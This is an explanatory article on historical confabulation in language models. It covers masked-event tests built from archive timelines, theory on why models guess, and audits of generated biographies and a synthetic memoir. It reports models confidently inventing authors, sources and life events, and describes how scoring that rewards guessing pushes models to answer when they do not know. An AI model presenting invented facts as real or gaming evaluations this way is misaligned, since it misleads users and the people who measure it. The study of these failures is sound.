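# Historical confabulation in language models and the masked-event test built from archive timelines

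## What historical confabulation is and how a missing-event test works

Historical confabulation occurs when a language model produces events, careers or whole lives that read like history but are false or have no support in the record. A language model is a computer program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It bases its predictions on patterns in its training data, the very large body of writing its developers used to build it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. Researchers can study historical confabulation with a missing-event test. They use archive documents to compile a dated list of events in a real person's life, hide one event, ask a model to supply it, and compare the answer with the hidden event.

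In *The Presence of Absence*, an essay on the Royal Historical Society's blog, the historian Lorna Waddington (2026) describes how such errors look to a specialist. She wanted the exact publication date of *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic German children's book of 1938, because its place among that year's events affects how historians read it. ChatGPT first named the book's publisher, Julius Streicher, as its author instead of Ernst Hiemer. When she pointed this out, ChatGPT corrected the name and, in the same session, mentioned an entry about the book in the diary of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. She checked the diary and found the entry. In a later session, ChatGPT stated that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In a third, it linked to a supposed scholarly resource that was actually a neo-Nazi edition with a preface honouring the publisher as a martyr. She writes that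 all four outputs came "with identical confidence", and she caught the errors only because she already knew the material.

Not all of this was invented. The diary reference was true, and the neo-Nazi edition exists, though the answer wrongly described it as scholarship. The wrong author is harder to classify because Streicher's name is connected with the book. The model may have made up the attribution to fill a gap in its knowledge, or it may have repeated a mistake in its training data, and a single answer isn't enough to tell which. In Waddington's clearest example of invention, she gave Google's Gemini a passage from *Mein Kampf* and asked for a source analysis. Gemini wrongly attributed the passage to *The Future of War* by the British military writer Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932, and supplied a plausible historical context for that book.

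### Two words from psychiatry

Researchers usually call any such output a hallucination, a broad term for output that is false or that the model's sources do not support. Confabulation is the kind of hallucination in which a model fills a gap in what it has learned with fluent, plausible, story-like text whose details are false or unsupported. Gemini's account of the Liddell Hart passage fits that description, but an arithmetic error would not.

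Psychiatrists used "hallucination" and "confabulation" long before computer scientists did, and some authors think computer scientists adopted the wrong word first. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience with no external cause. Language models have no senses, so Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, propose "confabulation" instead, the clinical name for a false memory that a person produces without meaning to deceive. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, add that the word carries less stigma for people with mental illness, and that healthy people also confabulate whenever they embellish a half-remembered story. NIST, the US standards agency, lists the risk under "confabulation" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) and treats "hallucination" as the colloquial name.

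The 2024 paper also offers some evidence for the "story-like" part of the definition. It trained a classifier to score how much a text resembles a story, from 0 to 1, and ran it over three collections of dialogue in which other researchers had labelled the false or unsupported replies. Those replies scored higher on average than truthful ones in all three collections: 0.620 against 0.518, 0.658 against 0.561, and 0.655 against 0.638. This is weaker evidence about models than it looks, because people wrote the replies in the first collection and ChatGPT wrote the false replies in the third on request. The differences may reflect made-up conversation in general as much as models' spontaneous errors.

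"Confabulation" comes from the Latin *fabula*, a story, as Bortolotti notes in *Stranger than Fiction* (2017). She describes the clinical case of Henry, a man with memory loss from frontal brain damage. Henry says he has been married for four months, but he has been married for 30 years. When somebody asks how he can have four children after four months of marriage, he replies, falsely, that they are adopted. The second falsehood supports the first by making his story coherent. Gemini's invented context did the same for its invented attribution, which is why coherence is a poor guide to truth in a model's account of the past.

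The borrowed word misleads in other respects. Even among patients, gap-filling explains only part of what doctors call confabulation. Schnider's *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (2013) separates stray errors in memory tests, false answers in conversation, fantastic tales, and false ideas that patients act on. A wish to fill gaps seems to account for some of the conversational errors, but his group found no link between that wish and the ideas patients act on. One of his patients, a retired psychiatrist in hospital after an aneurysm burst, confused her past with her present and kept walking out of therapy sessions because she believed she had patients to see. A language model has no past of its own to confuse with the present, so *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the likeness as one of behaviour, not mechanism. A "memory gap" in a model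 means that the training data had little on the subject, or that training failed to store it in the model's parameters.

"Confabulation" also compares models to humans, which is its supporters' objection to "hallucination". Saying that a speaker did not intend to deceive implies that the speaker could have intended to. Other critics prefer "bullshit", in the philosophical sense of talk produced without concern for its truth. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces this proposal to Hicks, Humphries and Slater. But "bullshit" also describes how humans talk, an objection that *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) credits to Gunkel and Coghlan.

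Technical authors have given "confabulation" narrower meanings, two of which conflict. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) define a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer may change if the model is run again on the same question. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* follows this usage and ties the instability to a lack of knowledge. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves the word for errors that persist whatever one changes when running the model, and tentatively attributes them to missing knowledge too. ChatGPT's denial of a diary entry that it had correctly cited in an earlier session is a good candidate for confabulation under the first definition but does not qualify under the second.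 The broader definition, text that fills a gap with false or unsupported detail, applies whether or not the error is stable, but it excludes mistakes repeated from training data, where de Boer and colleagues call the model "simply misinformed".

### From archive to ground truth

Waddington settled the question about Goebbels by consulting Goebbels's diary. The diary is a primary document, a record that comes directly from people involved in the events, such as a letter, an interview or a trial transcript. An archive is an organised collection of such documents. People choose what goes into it, and many lives leave little or no trace there. Waddington argues that training data is also an archive in this sense, because it reflects earlier decisions about what to record and digitise, made mostly in the West and by English speakers.

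A missing-event test turns part of an archive into something a computer can score. The researchers gather every document that mentions a chosen person and reduce them to a timeline, a dated list of one-sentence events in that person's life, each traced to a document. They then hide an event and use the hidden sentence as the ground truth, the record they treat as correct for scoring. This ground truth is a one-sentence summary of what the surviving documents support, so it can leave out some of what happened.

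In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) ran a missing-event test on the timelines of 156 little-known people from a digital archive of Black writing and thought. The test is a narrative cloze, which removes one event from a sequence and asks for it back. Nathanael Chambers and Dan Jurafsky had used this format on event sequences in 2008. Most work on hallucination tries to reduce it, but this group wanted to know whether a model's guesses could help historians with what archives left out, an idea they took from Saidiya Hartman's critical fabulation, so they used scores that reward good guessing.

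### An invented timeline

The timeline below shows how the test works. Everything in it is invented, including Hester Vann and the town of Marlow Ferry. The labels in the last column are the five event types that Sui and colleagues use. A role is a post or status, a relational event concerns dealings with other people, an agentive event is something the person does, an observational event is something the person witnesses, and a cognitive event is a belief or a change of mind.

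| Date | Event | Event type |
|---|---|---|
| September 1871 | Hester Vann becomes the teacher of a one-room school in Marlow Ferry. | Role |
| 1874 | Vann lodges with the printer Amos Teale and corrects proofs for his weekly newspaper. | Relational |
| May 1878 (masked event) | Vann opens an evening reading class for laundry workers in a church basement. | Agentive |
| November 1879 | Vann watches three laundry workers read aloud at a church meeting. | Observational |
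| 1883 | Vann comes to believe that adults learn to read faster than children. | Cognitive |

The model receives all five dates, four of the sentences, and a placeholder for the May 1878 sentence. It is instructed to supply the missing event in one concise sentence, without commentary. Suppose three models respond.

One writes, "Vann starts night lessons to teach washerwomen to read." This describes the same event as the hidden sentence in different words, so it counts as a hit.

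Another writes: "Vann publishes an article in Teale's newspaper calling for better pay for laundry workers." This guess is sensible because it fits the date, includes the printer and explains why Vann later took an interest in the laundry workers. But it is a different event, so it counts as a miss.

The last answer, "The other events do not show what Vann did in May 1878," is an abstention, meaning that the model states that it does not know.

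### Why a hit can still be an invention

Neither of the first two models had any document about May 1878, and each composed an event to suit the surrounding dates. The model that scored a hit had better clues, since women who read aloud in 1879 must have learned somewhere and Vann was a teacher. But nothing in the other four events establishes that the lessons took place at night. If the documents had recorded a Sunday class, the model would have written the same sentence from the same clues, and one of its details would have been false.

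Philosophers of memory noticed that people's confabulations can be true. A patient who has lost all access to his own biography may still, by luck, give his correct age. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, calls such cases veridical confabulation. In his account, a memory differs from a confabulation because the right causal chain links it to the past, and matching the facts doesn't establish that link. Bortolotti similarly prefers to define confabulation by missing evidence rather than by falsehood. The missing-event test is an extreme case because its designers pick people whom the model has probably not read about, so that it cannot recall the answer. If they succeed, every correct answer is a guess, however well the clues support it.

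A miss is ambiguous as well. A real Hester Vann could have opened her class and published an article on pay in the same month, even if the surviving documents mention only the class. An answer naming the article would then be true but still count as a miss. Sui and colleagues made this limit explicit when they had a history student label answers to calibrate their scoring. They told the student to judge the similarity of two events, "not their real-world historical accuracy". They also allowed small differences of detail, so a hit can contain a false detail.

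Abstention fares worst because the study's basic instruction leaves no room for it, and a sentence that admits ignorance is unlikely to resemble the hidden event closely enough to count as a match. The results suggest that refusing also lowers a model's score. Microsoft's Phi-4 matched 44.2 percent of masked events under the basic instruction. Under another prompt, which told models to write something plausible but factually incorrect, it often refused, and its score fell to 4.9 percent, near the bottom of the table. Other models also did worse under that prompt, so refusals probably do not explain the whole drop.

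Two models can get the same score while inventing events at very different rates. Suppose each is tested on 100 masked events. The first answers every time and gets 40 hits and 60 misses. The second gets 40 hits and 10 misses, and abstains on the other 50. Both score 40 percent, but the first gives six times as many answers that disagree with the record. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to permit abstention in the instruction and count it separately from a wrong answer.

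## Why language models invent events and lives

In May 2025 four researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different one. ChatGPT dated the dissertation to 2002, DeepSeek placed it at Harvard in 2005, and Llama placed it at MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong.

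*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses these answers to introduce its argument. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the model learns to predict text, which makes some invention almost unavoidable. Developers then try to correct the model, but they judge their success largely by tests that reward guessing.

### Facts that follow no pattern

A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. Models seldom get spelling and grammar wrong because these follow rules that recur constantly, but no such rule determines a person's birthday. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, illustrates this with pet photographs. Given enough labelled photographs, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no program can learn to work out a pet's birthday from its picture. Training text also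 doesn't label statements as true or false. If it never mentions a person's birthday, the true date and the 364 false ones look equally likely.

The proof compares writing statements with judging them. Suppose somebody uses the model as a judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods, and otherwise rejects it. Half the statements it judges are true and half are random falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

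rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misjudgement − (number of valid answers ÷ number of false answers) − δ

Miscalibration, written δ, is the gap between the share of the model's own output that lies above the cutoff and the share of real text that does. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by scaling the probabilities above the cutoff up or down.

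If a model has never read a person's birthday, the best it can do is spread its guesses evenly, giving each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects the true date along with all the false ones. Half the statements are true, so it misclassifies half of them. Doubling that error rate gives 1, and the other terms are tiny, so the model gives a false birthday almost every time.

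To estimate how often a model will meet such people, Kalai and colleagues borrow an idea from Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who has recorded 100 birds, 20 of them the only one of their species on the list, should put the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species at about 20 percent. The equivalent for a model is the singleton rate: the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N, the total number of training examples. For facts that follow no pattern, the following holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

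rate of false output ≥ singleton rate − (2 ÷ number of false answers) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is then 20 percent. The theorem's next two terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore give a false birthday at least 18 percent of the time if users asked about people as often as the text mentions them. The theorem also shows that some calibrated model could keep its error rate to about 20 percent. With only a million statements, the minimum error rate would drop below 8 percent, so the lower bound is strongest for large collections.

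The number of people mentioned only once indicates how many others the text has missed altogether. The model won't necessarily be wrong about the people mentioned once, since it can memorise a date from a single reading. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) name obituaries and the notes of town meetings as likely sources of facts that appear only once. Capitals of countries appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

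Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave the first version of the bound, for a simpler setting without questions or abstentions. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested it by varying the share of once-only facts and the miscalibration. Both affected the rate of invention, but the size of each effect varied so much with the model and the data that they treat the formula as a guide rather than a way to calculate exact rates. They also reduced invention by deliberately miscalibrating a model so that it favoured facts it had learned well.

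*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) draws attention to Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary facts, which a model has to read somewhere, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. A life contains both. A model has no way to work out the birthday of Hester Vann, the invented teacher in the sample timeline. But a model that has read about many nineteenth-century teachers can learn that such women took lodgings and taught evening classes, and can then write a typical life for her without any information about her own. The theorem's percentages don't apply to such events, because it assumes that each answer is random and that each fact has only one wording. The broader point still applies: a model that has learned the patterns but lacks the facts can write a plausible account that is false.

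Facts that appear only once in the training data cannot explain every invention. Models are notorious for making up references, even though scholars publicise their books and articles and the titles appear on web pages, CVs and reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

The bound does not apply to badly calibrated models. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise wrote "I don't know", would invent nothing. It would be badly calibrated because it would abstain far more often than its training text does, but nobody asking about history would mind that. Developers could in principle train a model to behave this way after pretraining.

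### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability p of being right, it scores p points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero. For example, a random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays can expect about 2.7 points, along with about 997 false dates. A model that abstains every time scores zero but gives no false dates.

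If wrong answers are penalized, a model should guess only when it is likely enough to be right. When a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). That threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 point and 75 percent for a penalty of 3 points. With the 1-point penalty, guessing a birthday at random would lose almost a full point on average.

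Few popular tests give credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten in 2025 and found that nine gave none. The exception, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its marking guide an abstention might still score below a passable answer with invented details.

Language models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they invent answers. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined to answer 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined 52 percent. The older model is slightly more accurate, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

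The arithmetic proves that the incentive exists, but not how much invention it causes. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed effect is indirect, because developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by their test scores. That is plausible, and the two mini models show that a developer can cut false answers sharply with little loss of accuracy. Measuring how much of the problem comes from the tests would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

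### Signals of an unfamiliar name

A model can abstain at the right moments only if its internal state distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't. Experiments on small open models have found signals that do this. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) wrote questions in eight categories, including celebrities, airports, proteins and medical conditions. Some questions named well-known subjects, such as Leonardo da Vinci, and others used made-up names. Given a made-up name, a model might abstain or invent a life, as in "Zahir Mansour is a famous pianist".

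The researchers ran the questions through the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and recorded its activations, the numbers each layer of the network computes as it processes text. They took these from layer 14, just before the model wrote its first word. They then compressed the activations to two dimensions and trained a simple classifier to separate questions about real subjects from questions about invented ones.

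A classifier trained only on celebrities sorted questions from the other categories with 95.8 percent accuracy. Training only on airports gave 74.3 percent, and training only on medical conditions gave 51.2 percent, which is about chance. A classifier trained on every category except celebrities made no mistakes on celebrities. The signal therefore extends well beyond one subject, though classifiers learn it poorly from some categories. It also seems to reflect more than the familiarity of a name. A classifier trained on questions that needed no knowledge of the person, such as what the last letter of "Marie Curie" is, did little better than chance on the original questions.

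Ardoin and colleagues then altered the model's activations along the direction that separated the two groups. Shifting them one way reduced invention about made-up subjects, and a moderate shift left answers about real subjects largely intact. For example, the unaltered model had listed symptoms for the made-up "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", while the altered model replied that there was no such disorder. Extreme shifts also made the model lose facts about real subjects, and strong shifts could make its output incoherent.

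Such interventions can give misleading results. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* examined features, which are patterns of activation that a second program extracts from a model. Changing a single feature did not improve the model's decisions about when to refuse. Removing 200 features at once had a large effect that looked like success, but a check of the answers showed that the model was inventing more about subjects it knew. Its wrong answers rose from 62 to 77 percent, and its right answers fell from 8 percent to zero.

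A model with a usable signal may still answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes its first word, it scores every candidate for that word. The researchers took the highest score among words that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among words that begin an admission of ignorance. A positive result meant the model leaned towards answering.

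This margin correctly ranked pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question about 81 percent of the time on average. Yet it was still positive for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 percent in the best model to 41 percent in the worst. Nguyen and colleagues traced the failure to a small part of each network, typically about 5 percent of its components. Components that promoted answering were more common in the earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining tended to act later and were often too weak to reverse the result.

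Moderately strengthening the late components cut unsupported answers from 29.6 to 19.7 percent, but it raised needless abstentions, where the model declined questions that had answers, from 32.0 to 41.5 percent. A small classifier that used the same components lowered needless abstentions to 12.7 percent and made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin did. So the networks contained more information about what they could answer than their behaviour reflected.

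It is not certain that the results of either experiment apply to obscure historical people. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that had no definite answer or lacked the necessary evidence, and they did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. A made-up name is also an imperfect substitute for a poorly documented real person, who may share a name with somebody better known.

### The pull of story form

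These signals help explain whether a model answers, but not why its answer so often describes a tidy career. Sui and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models have a "latent narrative impulse", a tendency to arrange the information they have into a consistent story and make up the missing details. Their evidence was that false replies in three dialogue collections scored higher as stories, on average, than true ones.

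In FaithDial and BEGIN, the gap in story score between false and truthful replies was a little over half of the typical spread among replies. In HaluEval it was only about a tenth of the spread, and the most story-like quarter of truthful replies scored slightly higher than the same quarter of false ones. By Sui and colleagues' estimates for FaithDial and BEGIN combined, the chance that a reply is false or partly false rises from about 59 percent at the bottom of the story-score scale to about 73 percent at the top, so even the least story-like replies in those collections are more likely than not to be at least partly false.

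They also argued that story form makes replies more coherent. Across 65,287 replies, the two did rise together, and the association was statistically significant, but with so many replies even a tiny association passes a significance test. The statistical model's pseudo R², a rough measure of how much of the variation it accounts for, was 0.004, so story form explains almost nothing about which replies were coherent.

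A correlation of this kind can't show that a model's capacity for storytelling causes its false statements. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested that idea by removing part of the capacity. They found 2,529 features in Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and 1,211 in Llama 3.1 (8 billion) that became more active as a text became more story-like, judged by how prominent its characters were, how its events were ordered and how vivid its world was. They removed these features and, for comparison, equal numbers of randomly chosen ones.

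The targeted removal worked as intended on stories. It reduced the prominence of characters in Llama's output by 1.53 points on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 0.06 points for random removal. Three of the researchers compared 90 pairs of Llama's stories without knowing which removal had been applied to each. By majority vote, they judged the story written after random removal to be more story-like in 78 pairs. After the targeted removal, Llama sometimes failed to produce a story, with responses such as "I don't know what to write about a disappearance."

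If storytelling drove confabulation, the same removal should have made models favour true or supported answers. The table below shows how much accuracy changed beyond the effect of random removal, in percentage points with 95 percent confidence intervals. For the last three tests, a positive number means the model preferred true or supported answers more often.

| Test | Gemma 2: original accuracy | Gemma 2: change | Llama 3.1: original accuracy | Llama 3.1: change |
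|---|---|---|---|---|
| English story endings (XStoryCloze) | 82.7% | −9.1 ± 2.3 | 85.0% | −6.4 ± 1.9 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 25.0% | +2.8 ± 2.2 | 28.9% | +2.5 ± 2.2 |
| Replies faithful to a source (FaithDial) | 67.6% | −2.0 ± 1.2 | 68.0% | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| Replies supported by evidence (BEGIN) | 85.5% | +0.5 ± 1.6 | 85.8% | +0.5 ± 1.4 |

Only TruthfulQA results moved clearly in the predicted direction, and the change was small. TruthfulQA is also the test least related to confabulation, because its questions cover popular misconceptions that a model may have read many times. FaithDial and BEGIN are more closely related, since they test whether a reply adds unsupported material. On those two tests, the removal had no measurable effect in three cases out of four, and it made Gemma slightly worse on FaithDial.

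Liu and colleagues note that they measured models' preferences between ready-made answers, not what the models would write freely. The results might differ for freely written biographies. Story form helps describe invented lives, but there is little evidence so far that it causes models to invent them.

### Why people with thin records fare worst

The shortage of text affects little-documented people most. A famous politician's date of birth may appear hundreds of times in a model's training data, while a village teacher's may never appear. A scoring rule or a better signal of unfamiliarity can change how the model responds when a fact is missing, but neither can supply the fact.

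Tests that reward guessing matter more for questions about obscure people than about famous ones, because the model is uncertain more often. The incentive to guess doesn't change the answer to a question about Einstein's birthday if the model already has it. But for 100 questions about forgotten schoolteachers, the incentive may determine whether the user gets invented biographies or answers of "I don't know."

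A missing-event test further encourages invention because the surrounding events give a model material for an answer, even if the model would decline to describe an unknown person. These events also narrow the possibilities, so a guess about what a teacher did between two jobs is much more likely to be right than a guess at her birthday.

### What newer models have changed

The *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues reports results for four leading models from late 2025 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. It gives each model one score without a penalty for errors and another that subtracts a point for each error, so the difference between the scores is the share of wrong answers. It also shows the effect of a simple check in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent.

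| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Without the check, these models gave false answers to between 28 and 47 percent of the questions. Gemini almost never declined to answer, so its low error rate came from getting more answers right. Claude declined a third of the questions, but 45 percent of the answers it gave were wrong. The check cut errors in every model, by two thirds or more in three of them, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

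Telling the models about the penalty in advance also helped. GPT-5's score with a one-point penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than they would have done by answering "I don't know" to every question.

A later model's knowledge improved more than its tendency to decline questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the website Live in the Future reported its results on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis. The model answered 57 percent of the questions correctly, the highest score on the test up to then. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten instead of declining, so more than a third of all its responses were false.

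These tests use facts that somebody has already looked up and recorded, so they probably understate the problem for people whose lives survive only in archives. Audits of generated biographies come closer to measuring that problem. Larger training sets and web search can fill many gaps, but only with text a computer can reach. A model can't search a box of letters that nobody has digitised, and if its instructions and training favour answering, it may answer anyway.

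## Checking historical statements directly against records

The most direct way to measure how often a model invents history is to have it write some and check the result against records. A missing-event test compares one sentence at a time with one thing a person did. Other tests ask a model for a whole biography, a diary entry, a museum label or an exam essay. The tests rely on different kinds of records, so they catch different errors.

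### Splitting a biography into claims

A generated biography usually mixes truth with invention, often in the same sentence. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) therefore split biographies into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The statement that Scipio Africanus was a Roman general and statesman becomes two atomic facts, to borrow an example from *It's All Training* (2026). Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, and paid freelancers to check every fact against English Wikipedia. A system's score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies it produced, with refusals excluded.

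ChatGPT scored 58 percent overall, with scores falling from 80 percent for the people who appeared most often in training text to 16 percent for the rarest. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5 percent, although it could have scored 100 percent by copying the right Wikipedia page. All three systems made more errors towards the end of a biography than at the start. These systems are long out of date, but many later tests still use the method.

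The score ignores what a biography leaves out. ChatGPT declined to write 14 percent of the biographies, and the average excludes those. A model could also score 100 percent by stating one safe fact about each person. As *OpenFActScore* (2025) notes, the method measures precision, the share of statements that are right, but not recall, the share of relevant facts that the text includes.

The label "not supported" also covers very different cases. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts. Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were missing from the pages where a reader would expect them, such as a statement that Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity. Three were the checkers' own mistakes, including a true statement that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which only the newspaper's page mentioned.

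Later methods changed the evidence, the labels and how claims are divided. SAFE (2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google searches. It also discards claims it considers irrelevant, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports the criticism that this removes many checkable claims. VeriScore (2024) has a third label for claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. *TriQua* (2026) scores a basic fact separately from its qualifiers, which suits history because models often get the event right but the date wrong.

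Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, used three labels on a much larger body of text. They had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in its own articles. For a sample of these, a second model extracted up to ten claims per article and compared them with Wikipedia. In a random sample of subjects that Wikipedia covers, it labeled 68.4 percent of the claims as supported and 1.2 percent as refuted, and could not settle the other 30.5 percent. A human who checked 99 of its verdicts, 33 of each kind, counted only 24 refutations, so the true share of refuted claims may be below 1.2 percent.

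In articles one link away from the starting point, Bush, Wikipedia supported 94.0 percent of claims and left 4.0 percent unsettled. Six links away, it supported 56.0 percent and left 43.0 percent unsettled. The share of refuted claims never exceeded 2 percent. In *LLMPEDIA*, a companion paper about the project's website, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) conclude that the model does not make more false claims about remote subjects, and that outside evidence does not cover the model's knowledge.

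Their figures don't establish that. Wikipedia can refute a claim only if it covers the matter, so as coverage thins, it can settle fewer claims, whether true or false. The same paper acknowledges that the evidence cannot show whether an unsettled claim is obscure knowledge or plausible hallucination. At least 96 percent of the claims that Wikipedia could settle were right at each distance they report, which counts in their favour, but those claims concern well-documented matters, where models do best anyway.

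More evidence can support a claim that was initially unsettled. In the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims, and other websites supported five of the remaining six. A village teacher would not have that meeting's large presence on the web. Saeed and Razniewski also warn that some of the articles may describe subjects that never existed.

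Many historical people have no encyclopedia entry to check statements against. In *KE-MHISTO*, Graciotti, Piano and colleagues (2025) had students mark the names in music periodicals, mostly from the nineteenth century, and look up each one in Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia. They found no entry for 30 percent of the names in the British periodicals and 28 percent in the Italian ones. To check statements about such people, a researcher needs records of their individual lives.

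### One life, checked scene by scene

Heather Renze is a writer and an early employee of the software company Evernote. In the summer of 2025 she used ChatGPT and the coding tool Cursor to draft a gift book about her life, with 366 first-person entries, one for each day of a leap year. Each entry was about 540 words long and centred on a remembered scene. The models received a template, two sample entries with some personal facts, and a quotation for the day. As far as the surviving logs show, they did not receive her memoirs or other records.

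In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) describes having the scenes checked before publication. The record consisted of two memoirs, 353,000 words of her published writing and talks, notes on her speaking career, a music catalogue with dated comments, and some web searches. She excluded the book itself and the chat logs because a generated text can't corroborate itself. AI agents built on Claude compared the main scene in each entry with this record and gave the scene one of four labels.

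| Label | Meaning | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The record corroborates the specific scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | Real person or setting, invented scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | Nothing in the record to anchor the scene | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The record shows that a claim is false | 19 | 5.2% |

Almost all the verified scenes were career facts or stories that Renze had told in public for years, such as joining Evernote as its eighth employee, or living on a sailboat in Mexico and in a motorhome at Disney World. One contradicted entry described a family motorhome trip to Disney "with the kids", but Renze has no children. This is a clear case of confabulation, because the vehicle and the place come from her life and the invented children fill a gap. The audit linked invented children to five entries. Other contradicted entries had her sailing across oceans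 or giving her first keynote speech in Antarctica.

### How far the labels can be trusted

Because a model had assigned the labels, Renze had two further AI raters, from a different family of models, each label a random sample of 60 entries. She measured their agreement with the original labels by Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

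A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. One rater chose the original label for 63.3 percent of its entries. Chance alone would produce 40.2 percent agreement, given how often the rater and the original auditor used each label, so kappa is 0.231 ÷ 0.598, or 0.387. The other rater agreed on 81.7 percent, for a kappa of 0.573. These values are conventionally called "fair" and "moderate".

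Raters disagreed mostly over whether to label entries "weak" or "unverified". One entry described Renze working 80-hour weeks at Evernote. Her job there is well documented, but the record doesn't mention those hours. The original auditor called the scene unverified because nothing in the record supported the claim, while both new raters called it weak because the setting was real. The instructions didn't define "setting", so either answer was reasonable. The share of entries judged to put an invented scene in a real setting ranged from 43 to 82 percent depending on the rater, so the figure of 227 deserves little weight. Checking each atomic fact separately would have avoided the problem here, because raters could have marked the job as supported and the hours as unsupported.

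Renze considers the simpler division, verified or not, reliable because the new raters agreed with it on 95.0 and 98.3 percent of entries. But the original auditor had verified only three of the 60 scenes in the first rater's sample, so a rater who rejected every entry without reading it would also have reached 95 percent agreement. The first rater confirmed one of the three and verified another scene that the auditor had not. The second rater verified none. The new ratings therefore support the finding that very few scenes match the record, but they give little reason to trust the particular list of 12.

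### The rerun with newer models

In August 2026 Renze repeated the exercise for 60 of the days with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, using the same template and quotations. New AI raters, which were not told which model had written each entry, verified none of the 120 scenes. Of the original entries for those days, 98.3 percent had failed verification. GPT-5.4 then wrote another 60 entries, this time with excerpts from Renze's records and instructions to use only corroborated material and to say when it lacked the information. The raters verified 10 of these, a failure rate of 83.3 percent.

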